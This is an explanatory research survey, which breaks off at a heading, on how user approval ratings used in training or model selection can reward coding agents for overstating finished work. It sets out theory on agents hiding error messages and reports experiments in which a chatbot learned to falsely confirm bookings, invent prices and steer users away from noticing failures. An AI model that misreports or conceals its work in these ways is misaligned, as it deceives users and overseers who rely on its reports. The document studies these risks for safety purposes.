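# User approval ratings as a training signal and overstated claims of completed work by AI agents

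## User approval signals and agents' reports of finished work

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands at a user's request, then writes a report of what it did. Users often accept or rate the work based on that report. Companies that make agents collect these reactions and use some of them to train the next model or choose which model to release. If reports claim more than the agents did, and users approve the work before they find out, this practice could teach agents to overstate their work.

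In an ordinary case, a programmer asks an agent to fix a rounding error in an invoicing program. The agent edits three files, runs the tests for one of them, and reports, "Fixed. All tests pass." The programmer reads the report and clicks accept. Two days later a customer complains of a wrong total, and the programmer traces the fault to a file whose tests the agent never ran. The work record, meaning the log of the agent's commands, their outputs and its file changes, showed from the start that the agent had run tests for only one file, but the programmer had no particular reason to check the record. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, note that the report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work.

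### What each approval signal records

An approval signal is any record of a user's reaction that a developer can count. Five kinds matter for coding agents, and they differ mainly in how much the user has learned by the time the product records the signal.

The most familiar approval signal is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside a response. Users normally press it just after reading the response, when they may have seen little besides the agent's words. Some products instead show two responses and ask which one the user prefers. Few people use such buttons. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a similar signal to the thumbs-up, the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's chatbot. They found it on about 0.1% of messages, often as a friendly way to end a conversation.

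A satisfaction question asks the user to score the agent's performance, usually at the end of a session or a stretch of work. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, added such a question to OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each time the agent went from "running" to "stopped", the chat window showed a request for a rating out of five stars. About 5% of users gave one, and the average was 4.07. The question therefore appears when the agent decides to stop, while the user has the latest report on screen but has had no time to try the latest changes.

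An acceptance click is the user's decision to keep the agent's edits. In the code editor VS Code, according to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, the user can choose Keep or Undo for one change, for one file or for everything at once. Staging the changes, a routine step before saving them to the project's history, automatically counts as keeping them. Microsoft's *AI settings reference* also lists a setting, off by default, that accepts edits after a delay without any click. The click looks the same in the data whether the user read every line or none. Even a careful reader can miss something, because the list of pending edits omits changes that the agent made through terminal commands. Companies count these clicks. Anthropic, for example, gives organisations that use its Claude Code agent a dashboard with lines of code accepted and the share of suggestions accepted.

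Whether an edit survives is a slower signal. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes the "Keep Rate" at Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, which is the fraction of an agent's changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. By then the user may have run the program, or a colleague may have reviewed the code. The invoicing fix would still be in place after a day, but probably not after a week. Keep Rate is therefore close to a hindsight rating, which a user gives after learning how the result turned out. It is still imperfect, because a faulty edit also survives if nobody notices the fault.

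The fifth signal is the tone of the user's next message. Cursor has a language model read that message and judge whether the user was satisfied. Heule and Katz treat moving on to the next feature as a strong sign that the agent did its job, and a pasted stack trace (the error listing of a crashed program) as a reliable sign that it did not. How much the user knows when they write the message depends on how long they waited and whether they tried the code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor's model usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The invoicing programmer moved on at once, so they would have counted as satisfied.

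### How a signal changes a model

User approval affects a model most directly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and each one receives a score, called a reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a procedure that makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Developers normally combine several reward signals, such as those for correctness and safety, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. A user's thumbs-up can be one of these signals, as it was in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Cursor similarly turns its users' responses to edits into rewards.

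Direct reward can score only outputs that drew a reaction, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict people's ratings or choices and then scores outputs in their place. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a reward model imitating them, score highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the standard version into three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow requests, then collects human preferences and fits a reward model to them, and finally optimises the language model for high scores from the reward model.

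The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, and that the probability of a person choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between the two scores. For responses $i$ and $j$ with scores $r_i$ and $r_j$,

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

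$$-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

over all the recorded pairs.

Suppose users compare an overstated report with an honest report of the same work and choose the overstated one 60% of the time. Under the formula, the overstated report scores $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points, higher. The reward model will tend to extend that lead to similar reports that no user has rated. The formula doesn't account for whether the work was correct. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only the better of the two, and both may be wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions, including that a single number captures a preference and that it doesn't matter who is judging, and adds that real data often violate them. The assumption about judges matters a lot for agents, because a choice by someone who ran the program counts as much as a choice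 by someone who read only the report.

Users give thumbs and hearts to one response at a time, with no rejected alternative for comparison. Han and colleagues therefore trained their reward model as a classifier to estimate the probability that a response would receive a Love reaction. In a side experiment on a public dataset, this method was only 3% less accurate at ranking responses than the pairwise method. But the classifier was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it was likely to be useful only for tone and style.

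Developers can also use ratings to filter training examples. In rejection sampling, the model writes many responses to each prompt, often 10 to 30 or more. The reward model scores them, and the developer trains the model to imitate the best ones. The score only determines which responses the model imitates, so if the scoring favours confident reports, the training set will be full of them. A developer could also filter by raw acceptance clicks, keeping only the sessions that users accepted.

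Model selection involves no training on the ratings. In an A/B test, the developer randomly gives each user one of two versions and releases the one that gets better reactions. Chen and colleagues used their star ratings to compare models this way. Satisfaction was 7.8% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4, even though GPT-5 scored higher on six of seven coding benchmarks. Users may have had good reasons for their preference, but the result shows that choosing by ratings can lead to a different model than choosing by benchmark scores. Han and colleagues proposed blocking any release for which their reward model predicted fewer Love reactions, provided that separate checks for factuality and safety stayed in place.

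Selection between candidate models is easy to overlook because it leaves no trace in the training data. If users rate one candidate higher because it overstates its work more often, it wins the test and becomes the starting point for the next round. Anthropic's *Data usage* states that the company cannot use answers to Claude Code's question "How is Claude doing this session?" to train its models, and describes the survey as a product satisfaction metric. That kind of ban alone would not stop a company from comparing two versions on their survey scores.

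### Overstated completion claims

A completion claim is an agent's statement that a task is finished, that a fix works or that a check has passed. It is overstated when it goes beyond what the work record supports. Yang and colleagues use a wider category, "unfaithful reporting", which covers any false or unsupported claim by an agent about its own actions and results, including wrong counts and mistaken explanations. An overstated claim can follow a lot of real work. In one of their cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had uploaded to the wrong repository, so the pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) that the user wanted to update had not changed. The record supported claims that the tests had passed and that the agent had uploaded its work, but not that the task was finished.

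An overstated claim can also turn out to be true. An agent that says the tests pass without having run them has claimed more than its record supports, even if the tests would have passed. But Yang and colleagues marked a claim as unfaithful only when they found evidence against it or an identifiable assertion that the records did not establish, so a missing test was not enough by itself.

An agent can overstate its work without cheating on the tests, which would mean deleting a failing check or writing code that games it. In the experiments of *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents produced 13 confirmed over-claims, including two messages that announced completion when the code passed none of the hidden tests. The author also screened the agents' work for tampering and found no added skip markers, which tell the test software not to run a test, and no case in which the agent's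 version of the tests passed while the original tests failed. An agent can also tamper with the tests without overstating anything, if it deletes a failing check and plainly tells the user so.

An honest report of poor work is not an overstatement. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compares the agents' final reports with the record of development. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. One agent reported that its web-research tool was complete and validated and that every citation resolved, one round after an automatic judge had found no matching citations. Failure on later tests did not by itself count against a report about earlier testing, which is sensible because an agent can accurately describe what it tested and still have built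 something that breaks.

The definition does not depend on intent. Explyt, a software vendor, describes a bug report from April 2026 in which GitHub's Copilot agent asked a testing tool to run a test by a name that matched no tests. The tool ran nothing but returned a success code, and the agent told the user that all tests had passed. The maintainers traced the error to the tool and fixed it there. The agent's claim went beyond the record, though it would be odd to call it a lie. The user reacts to the words on the screen, whether a misleading tool, a careless inference or something like deception produced them, so a training process that rewards the reaction will reward the words in every case.

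### The causal chain

The concern is that training on user approval causes agents to overstate the work they have finished. This causal claim is true only if five conditions all hold. Frequent overstatement alone would not establish it, because agents could acquire the habit from another part of their training.

1. Agents' reports overstate the work. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports they sampled.

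2. Users cannot check the work before they react, or do not. This condition is known as partial observation: the rater sees only some of what the agent did. The invoicing programmer could have run the remaining tests in minutes, whereas someone with no programming skill might have had no way to check.

3. Users react better to the overstated report than to an honest report of the same work. The comparison has to hold the work fixed, since high ratings for tasks that really succeeded show only that users like success. It is not obvious how it would come out. Some users may well prefer "I tested one file of three", which tells them where to look.

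4. The reaction enters training or selection. Practice varies between products. Lambert notes that some applications use the preferences they collect to train future models, and others only to compare existing ones.

5. The behaviour grows, so that the next model overstates more than the last. Han and colleagues saw growth of this kind in a much simpler habit. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a Love reaction. When the researchers gave predicted Love reactions the largest weight they tried, real ones rose by 28%, and the share of responses containing "bye" went from 0.72% to 2.8%. "All tests pass" is also a short, pleasing phrase at the end of an exchange, but a user can eventually discover that it was wrong, and that discovery could push the reward the other way.

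## Theory: what ratings reward when users see only part of the work

Two conditions in the causal chain depend on what users can see: that they react before checking the work, and that they react better to an overstated report than to an honest one. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of raters who see only part of what an agent did. One motivating case was ChatGPT with web browsing, where users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the pages the model read. They proved that training on such ratings can favour agents that look better than they are, or that sacrifice useful work to make a good impression.

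### Real value and apparent value

In the model, an agent's work is a sequence of states $s$, which contains everything relevant to the task, such as which files changed and which commands failed. A function $G(s)$ gives the real value of that sequence to the rater. The agent sees the states in full. The rater sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log, and forms a belief $B(s' \mid o)$, which assigns a probability to each sequence $s'$ that might lie behind the observation $o$. The rater then judges the work by its average value under that belief:

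$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

When the rater compares two pieces of work, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each choice, using these apparent values instead of the hidden scores.

A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Its real quality $J(\pi)$ is the average of $G$ over the sequences it produces, and its apparent quality $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ is the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. Standard RLHF treats the rater's choices as judgments of the work itself. Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and a fixed observation for each state, standard RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. Training then favours the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$.

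In the invoicing case, the programmer approved a fix that looked finished, but the agent had only partly tested it. Training on that approval would reward the agent for delivering a partly tested fix.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the rater's overestimation and underestimation separately. For a sequence $s$, the overestimation error is $E^+(s) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s))$, and the underestimation error is $E^-(s) = \max(0,\, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$. Their averages over a policy's sequences are $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$.

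Deceptive inflation and overjustification are defined by comparing a policy with a reference policy, and neither definition depends on intent. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher than the reference policy's, so the rater is more mistaken in the agent's favour and the policy scores better. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its $J$ are both lower, so the agent corrects a rater who thinks too little of its work but gives up real value to do so. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser on last week's work, when fifteen minutes would have left time to plan the next steps.

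Their main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that is optimal for $J$ but not for $J_{\text{obs}}$, and let $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ be optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not for $J$. Then $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$. The proof is short. For any sequence, $E^+ - E^-$ equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$, so for any policy

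$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

$\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than $\pi^*$, so the right-hand side is larger for $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$. The left-hand side must then be larger too, which requires a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. A higher overestimation error combined with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error combined with the lower $J$ is overjustification.

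The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss. It also doesn't apply when the policy that looks best really is best, which can happen even if the rater overestimates that policy.

Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model and instead adjusts the language model itself until its probabilities fit the recorded choices. DPO has the same problem because, as Lang and colleagues point out, it belongs to a family of methods that converge on the policy favoured by an implicit reward, the one that best explains people's choices. If people chose from partial observations, that implicit reward is again $G_{\text{obs}}$.

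### An agent that can hide its errors

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that installs graphics drivers and can then choose to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The rater sees a log. The agent can add a shell instruction that discards error messages, so a failed CUDA installation leaves no trace in the log but a successful one still produces a success message. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. A visible CUDA failure loses 5 points, and a hidden one loses $5 + r$, where $r$ is the rater's extra dislike of concealment.

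If a log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent never tried or it failed and hid the error. Let $h$ be the probability that the rater assigns to the hidden failure.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | CUDA message in the log | Real value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | none | $1$ | $1 - h(5+r)$ |
| tries CUDA openly and fails | error | $-4$ | $-4$ |
| tries CUDA with errors hidden and fails | none | $-4-r$ | $1 - h(5+r)$ |
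| tries CUDA either way and succeeds | success | $11$ | $11$ |

Hiding a failure looks better than showing it when $1 - h(5+r) > -4$, which simplifies to

$$h < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With $r = 1$, ratings favor concealment unless the rater is at least 5/6 (about 83%) sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. This threshold is high because the missing message also has an innocent explanation. With $r = 5$, the threshold drops to one half.

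Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, $r$ is 1 and $h$ is one half. Trying it with errors visible is worth 3.5 points on average and appears to be worth the same. Trying it with errors hidden is worth only 3 points but appears to be worth 4.5, so training favors hiding errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation.

More suspicion doesn't always help. If the installation succeeds less than a third of the time, the agent should install the drivers and stop. Lang and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF never teaches the agent to stop in this case, as long as success is possible at all, because stopping always leaves the suspicious log, whereas trying with errors hidden leaves it only after a failure. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, $r$ is 1 and the rater is 90% suspicious. Stopping is worth 1 point but appears to be worth −4.4, while an open attempt is worth −2.5 and appears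 to be worth the same. Training therefore favors the open attempt. This is called overjustification, since the agent takes on a job that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

The researchers checked the threshold in a simulation. A synthetic rater supplied choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible sequences, a regression estimated the value of each state from those choices, and a standard planning algorithm computed the best policy for the estimated values. The researchers fixed the chance of success at one half and varied $r$ and $h$. The learned policy switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the formula predicts. The simulation involved no language model or human rater, so it confirms the algebra and the learning procedure but provides no evidence about real users.

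In their second example, the agent gets credit for work it never did. It installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a numerical library. NumPy's installer prints nothing when it succeeds, so a rater who sees no message may conclude that NumPy is installed. If the installation has a 50% chance of success and cluttering the log carries a penalty of 1, the threshold for the rater's confidence that silence means success is 30%. When that confidence was 90%, the trained agent skipped the NumPy installation, and the rater overvalued its work by 4.5 points. At 10%, the agent installed NumPy but turned on the verbose logging that the rater disliked. The simulated behaviour matched the theory in all but four of the settings the researchers tried.

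### When the agent writes the report

Lang and colleagues deliberately exclude agents that describe their own results, such as a system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that they are growing. In their model, observations depend only on the state of the environment, so the agent can remove an error from the log but can't add a success message after a failure. The model therefore doesn't cover a coding agent's final report.

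The theorem still applies if the state includes the words on the user's screen, because the observation is then a fixed function of the state. The CUDA example already does this in part, since it has separate states for open and hidden failures.

But the incentive to mislead becomes stronger. Suppose the CUDA agent can write "CUDA installed successfully" after a failure, and the rater believes such messages with probability $b$. With the same payoffs, the false message looks like $11b - (4+r)(1-b)$ and an admitted failure looks like $-4$. The false message therefore looks better whenever

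$$b > \frac{r}{15+r}.$$

With $r = 1$, that is 1/16. The rater would have to disbelieve about 94% of success messages before the agent scored better by admitting failure, whereas 83% suspicion is enough for a silent log. Silence can earn the agent at most 1 point, by making it look as if it never tried, while a false success message can earn the full 11. Lang and colleagues don't calculate this case, but it follows from their payoffs. An assistant has the same incentive to confirm a booking it never made.

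The rater's belief is also harder to treat as fixed when the agent writes the report. The belief is then about the agent's honesty, which may change as training continues, rather than about what a missing log message means, as in the CUDA example. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study assistants whose actions directly affect what a human observes. They prove that a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning that events to which the human gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. If the policy changes between rounds, the human can still do this by knowing the starting policy, the rule by which it changes, and how the environment works. They also describe a naive human who takes every observation at face value. Users of a coding agent rarely know how a company is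 retraining it, and the invoicing programmer is close to the naive case.

### A worked example with users who check

Real users differ in how much they check, and some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose 90% of users approve when the agent succeeds. If it fails and says so, 20% approve. If it fails and claims success, 90% of the users who don't check approve, but only 5% of those who check before rating. When a share $c$ of users check, the false claim earns an average approval of

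$$0.9(1-c) + 0.05c = 0.9 - 0.85c.$$

The false claim gets a higher average rating than the honest report of failure when $0.9 - 0.85c > 0.2$, which holds if fewer than about 82% of users check.

An A/B test might compare an honest model, which succeeds on 70% of tasks and admits every failure, with an overclaiming model, which succeeds on 65% and always claims success.

| Average approval | $c = 0.3$ | $c = 0.75$ | $c = 0.9$ |
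|---|---|---|---|
| False claim after a failure | 0.645 | 0.26 | 0.135 |
| Honest report of a failure | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Honest model, all tasks | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Overclaiming model, all tasks | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

If 30% of users check, the overclaiming model wins easily despite doing worse work, and it would still win if it succeeded on only 18% of tasks. If 90% check, false claims get lower ratings than admissions and the honest model wins. If between about 71% and 82% check, the honest model wins the A/B test because its better work makes up for its admissions, but training on individual ratings still rewards each false claim.

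The 82% figure depends heavily on how users rate honest reports of failure. If half of them approved of such reports, the threshold would fall to 47%. Harsher ratings for false claims would help much less, because approval can't go below zero. Even if no user who caught a false claim approved, 78% of users would still have to check. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained models with a similar ordering of rewards. Undetected lies ranked above the truth, and detected lies ranked below it. They found undetected deception in 14% of their largest model's answers, even with a detector set to catch 99% of lies.

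A reward model can weaken the effect of checking. If it scores only the text of the report, it gives a true "Done" and a false one the same score. Even if every user checked, the overclaiming model's "Done" reports would score 0.60 on average, because 65% of them are true, while an admission of failure would still score 0.20. The reward model would therefore score "Done" higher at any level of checking, unless its input also included the work record or some other sign of which claims were false.

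Task difficulty also affects whether false claims become more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how optimising a reward changes how often any trait appears in a model's responses. Under weak optimisation, a trait becomes more common on a given prompt if responses with it earn a higher average reward than responses without it. When the trait is a false claim of completion, the responses without it include genuine successes as well as admitted failures.

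Suppose 30% of users check the work and the untrained model admits half of its failures. With the invented approval rates, training then makes false claims more common on tasks where the model succeeds less than about 47% of the time. On easier tasks, false claims become rarer because successes get even more approval and replace some of them. But a false claim still gets more approval than an admission, so a growing share of the remaining failures comes with a false claim.

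Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction on sycophancy. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they sampled 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and correction did on the rest. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. The experiment supports the mechanism, but it didn't test claims of completed work.

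### Distrust, selective rating and other rewards

The worked example assumes that users fully trust every claim they don't check. Users who have been misled before may be less trusting. Suppose 30% still check, and the rest approve of only half the claims, whether true or false. A false claim then earns 0.365, compared with 0.20 for admitting failure, and the overclaiming model still wins the A/B test by 0.53 to 0.49. General distrust also lowers the ratings of honest successes. It could reward agents for adding evidence that users don't need, as the rater's suspicion did in the CUDA example.

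Distrust is more effective when users can direct it at the model that overclaims. Lang and colleagues prove that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ if the rater knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it, though they call this case unrealistic. Users of the overclaiming version might come to recognise its habits and rate it accordingly during a long A/B test, but in a short test users would bring the same expectations to both versions.

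The example also assumes that everyone leaves a rating, but in practice few users do. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave ratings. They cite a deployed system where 34% of the feedback was positive but the corrected quality estimate was 83%. In their simulations with a public dataset, the plain average of the ratings differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points.

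Such errors don't necessarily change which model wins. If unhappy users rate five times as often as happy ones, the scores in the worked example at $c = 0.3$ fall from 0.69 to 0.31 for the honest model and from 0.81 to 0.46 for the overclaiming one, which still wins. But the honest model wins the A/B test if users who catch a false claim rate about three times as often as everyone else. They would have to rate about eleven times as often for a false claim to earn a lower average rating than an admission.

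Selection can also work in the other direction. A user who presses thumbs-up immediately hasn't checked the work, and one who runs the program first may never come back to rate it. If 30% of users check but they rate half as often as those who don't, about 18% of ratings come from users who checked.

Developers could instead infer satisfaction from what users write next, but that signal is noisy too. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that using the content of such feedback improved models on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

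A reward for correct work encourages the agent to fail less often, but the approval signal still determines how it reports the failures that remain. If hidden tests check the code, a failed task gets the same test score whether the agent admits the failure or claims success. To counter the approval signal's effect on reporting, the developer needs a reward that depends on whether the report matches the work record. At $c = 0.3$, false claims receive 0.445 more approval than admissions, so a check that caught half of the false claims would need a penalty of at least 0.89, nearly the whole approval scale, to remove the advantage.

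Correctness has more influence in model selection, where the developer compares whole models. The honest model succeeds on 5 percentage points more tasks but scores 12 points lower on approval, so the developer would choose it if they gave task success more than about 2.4 times the weight of approval.

### Modelling the rater's blind spots

If the developer knew what the rater believed, they could assign credit correctly. Approval based on "All tests pass" would count as evidence that the rater values passing tests, and the agent wouldn't get credit for tests it never ran. Lang and colleagues tried this in their installation examples by building the synthetic rater's exact beliefs into the learning procedure. They chose four cases where ordinary RLHF had led to a suboptimal policy, and the corrected method found the best policy in three.

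In the remaining case, a CUDA installation with a 50% chance of success and a rater who thought error suppression as likely as not, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the ratings determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by the rater's belief. If the rater considers them equally likely, adding 100 points to success with suppression and subtracting 100 from success without it leaves every rating unchanged. The adjusted values fit the feedback perfectly but still reward suppression.

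Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty "ambiguity", and more ratings of the same kind can't remove it. They give an example in which values that fit all the feedback lead to a policy even worse than the one that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. The other CUDA case had the same ambiguity, and they attribute its good result to luck. Only the two NumPy cases had no ambiguity, so the theory guarantees just those two of the three successes. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

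The method also requires knowledge that no developer has. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider it unrealistic to assume that people assign probabilities to whole sequences of states. They suppose instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether the bug is gone or the tests passed, and that a belief is an estimate of how strongly each feature is present. The ambiguity disappears if different observations produce beliefs varied enough to separate the values of all feature combinations that can occur.

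Developers don't know users' features either, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement further. A belief model "covers" the true one if it can represent every set of values and feedback that the true one allows. If it also leaves no ambiguity, it can replace the true model. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but haven't tested this.

Developers could also let raters see more. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive ratings based on the full work record with many cheap ones based on partial views, or letting raters question the agent about the parts they can't see. Hindsight ratings also give raters more information.

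## Experiments that train models on simulated user approval

Approval based on a partial view of the work can reward an agent for hiding its failures, but a language model trained to be honest might never start hiding them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by training chatbots on approval from simulated users, other language models told to rate replies as a user would. In one of their four environments, the chatbot tries to make a booking, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. The chatbot must then decide what to report, much like a coding agent at the end of a task.

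### The booking environment

The booking environment has four sub-environments: flights, hotels, restaurants and events. Each has 3,200 starting situations, 12,800 in all, which the researchers generated with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a typical situation, a user wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton* for their parents' anniversary. The assistant asks for the date and theatre, the user gives them, and the assistant calls its tool, which returns a database error. Training starts after the error and covers the assistant's next two replies.

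The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. The same model also played the user, writing the follow-up messages and rating each reply from 1 to 10.

The tool fails every time, so the assistant never completes any work and the ratings can differ only because of what it writes. This provides the comparison the causal chain requires, between an overstated and an honest report of the same work. But unlike real agents, this assistant can't earn better ratings by doing the job better.

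The prompts matter for interpreting the results. The assistant's instructions said that the user can't see error messages and won't learn of an error unless the assistant mentions it. They also told the assistant to give ticket details only if those came from a successful tool call. The rater's instructions, only a few lines long, told it to take the user's perspective and mark down long and repetitive replies, and added that "The user doesn't like errors." That line came close to telling the rater to give admitted errors low ratings. The prompt didn't ask for high ratings for false confirmations, but the simulated user couldn't tell them from real ones.

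### Iterated KTO, step by step

Since thumbs-up ratings don't come in pairs, Williams and colleagues trained the assistant with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single responses labelled good or bad. KTO compares the model in training, $\pi$, with a fixed reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a response $y$ in a conversation $x$, the quantity

$$r = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

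measures how much more likely training has made that response. Apart from weights that balance the two kinds of example, the loss to minimise is

$$1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z)) \ \text{ for a thumbs-up}, \qquad 1 - \sigma(\beta(z - r)) \ \text{ for a thumbs-down}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The term $z$ estimates how far the model has drifted overall from the reference, and $\beta$ (0.1 in these experiments) controls how sharply the loss responds to changes in $r$. Training makes approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely. An example loses its influence once the model has moved far enough in the desired direction, because the logistic curve flattens.

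The researchers repeated this in rounds, to imitate a company that keeps retraining its chatbot on new feedback:

1. The current model holds conversations from a sample of starting situations, 160 per environment in the standard settings.
2. The rater scores each reply. The researchers average the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the rater model gives to each, so a rater split evenly between 7 and 8 gives 7.5. They then average the scores of the replies in a conversation.
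3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. From 160 conversations, that makes ten of each, and the rest play no part in training.
4. Each assistant reply in the selected conversations becomes a training example, together with the messages before it, and the model trains on these examples once.
5. The updated model begins the next round.

The researchers ranked the conversations because language models were very bad at giving thumbs ratings sparingly when asked directly. Ranking makes the labels relative, so if most replies in a round admit the error, a reply can earn a thumbs-up just by being vaguer than the others.

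The researchers trained the model until its ratings stopped rising, then evaluated the version with the highest average rating, which they expected a developer to choose. The approval ratings therefore affected both how the final model was trained and which version was selected. An earlier experiment trained the model to imitate the best conversations and didn't use the worst ones. It gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, so the effect doesn't depend on KTO.

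### What the assistant learned

The average rating in the booking environment rose from 2.9 to 8.3 out of 10, although the tool never worked. Before training, the assistant's behaviour was almost entirely unproblematic. When a tool error interrupted a request for a film festival pass, the assistant told the user about a slight technical issue and offered to try again. After training, it claimed to have found the information, made up a price of $50 for a weekend pass and offered to book it. In another conversation, it confirmed a table for two at a restaurant whose reservation system was down.

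Williams and colleagues describe two other behaviours besides false claims of success. The assistant learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Sometimes it carried on as if nothing had happened and asked for more details. Only the false claims of success are overstated completion claims, but all three behaviours keep the user from learning about the failure. A coding agent that failed to build a feature might similarly suggest that the feature isn't worth having, or ask an unnecessary question about it, and a count of false "Done" messages would miss both responses.

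The researchers gave the trained model a hidden scratchpad where it could plan before answering. In one example, a user wanted to fly to Bali. The original model planned in its notes to apologize for the error, while the trained model planned a helpful response that would avoid mentioning it, so it hadn't simply overlooked the error. With the scratchpad, the trained model typically stopped inventing bookings but still didn't disclose the failure.

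The other environments help separate false reports from flattery. In the political environment, users ask leading questions and rate agreement highly. In the therapy environment, they want encouragement for harmful habits such as gambling. In the advice environment, they are undecided about doing something risky, and the assistant earns higher ratings if they do it and enjoy it. The researchers also tested each trained model in the other environments. The table gives average ratings out of 10 for two of these tests.

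| Model trained on | Rating on bookings | Rating on political questions |
|---|---|---|
| no user feedback | 2.9 | 6.8 |
| bookings | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| political questions | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| therapy conversations | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| advice on risky choices | 7.7 | 6.4 |

Training the model to flatter users' politics didn't raise its ratings on bookings, and training on bookings hardly changed its ratings on politics. But the model trained to give advice, which had learned to leave out the bad consequences of risky choices, also lied consistently about bookings. Leaving out bad news in one setting may therefore carry over to another more easily than agreeing with people's opinions does. The ratings measure lying only indirectly, and the results come from one small model. Still, they are a reason not to treat evidence about flattery as evidence about completion claims.

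Harmful behaviours also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

### Targeting the users who reward it

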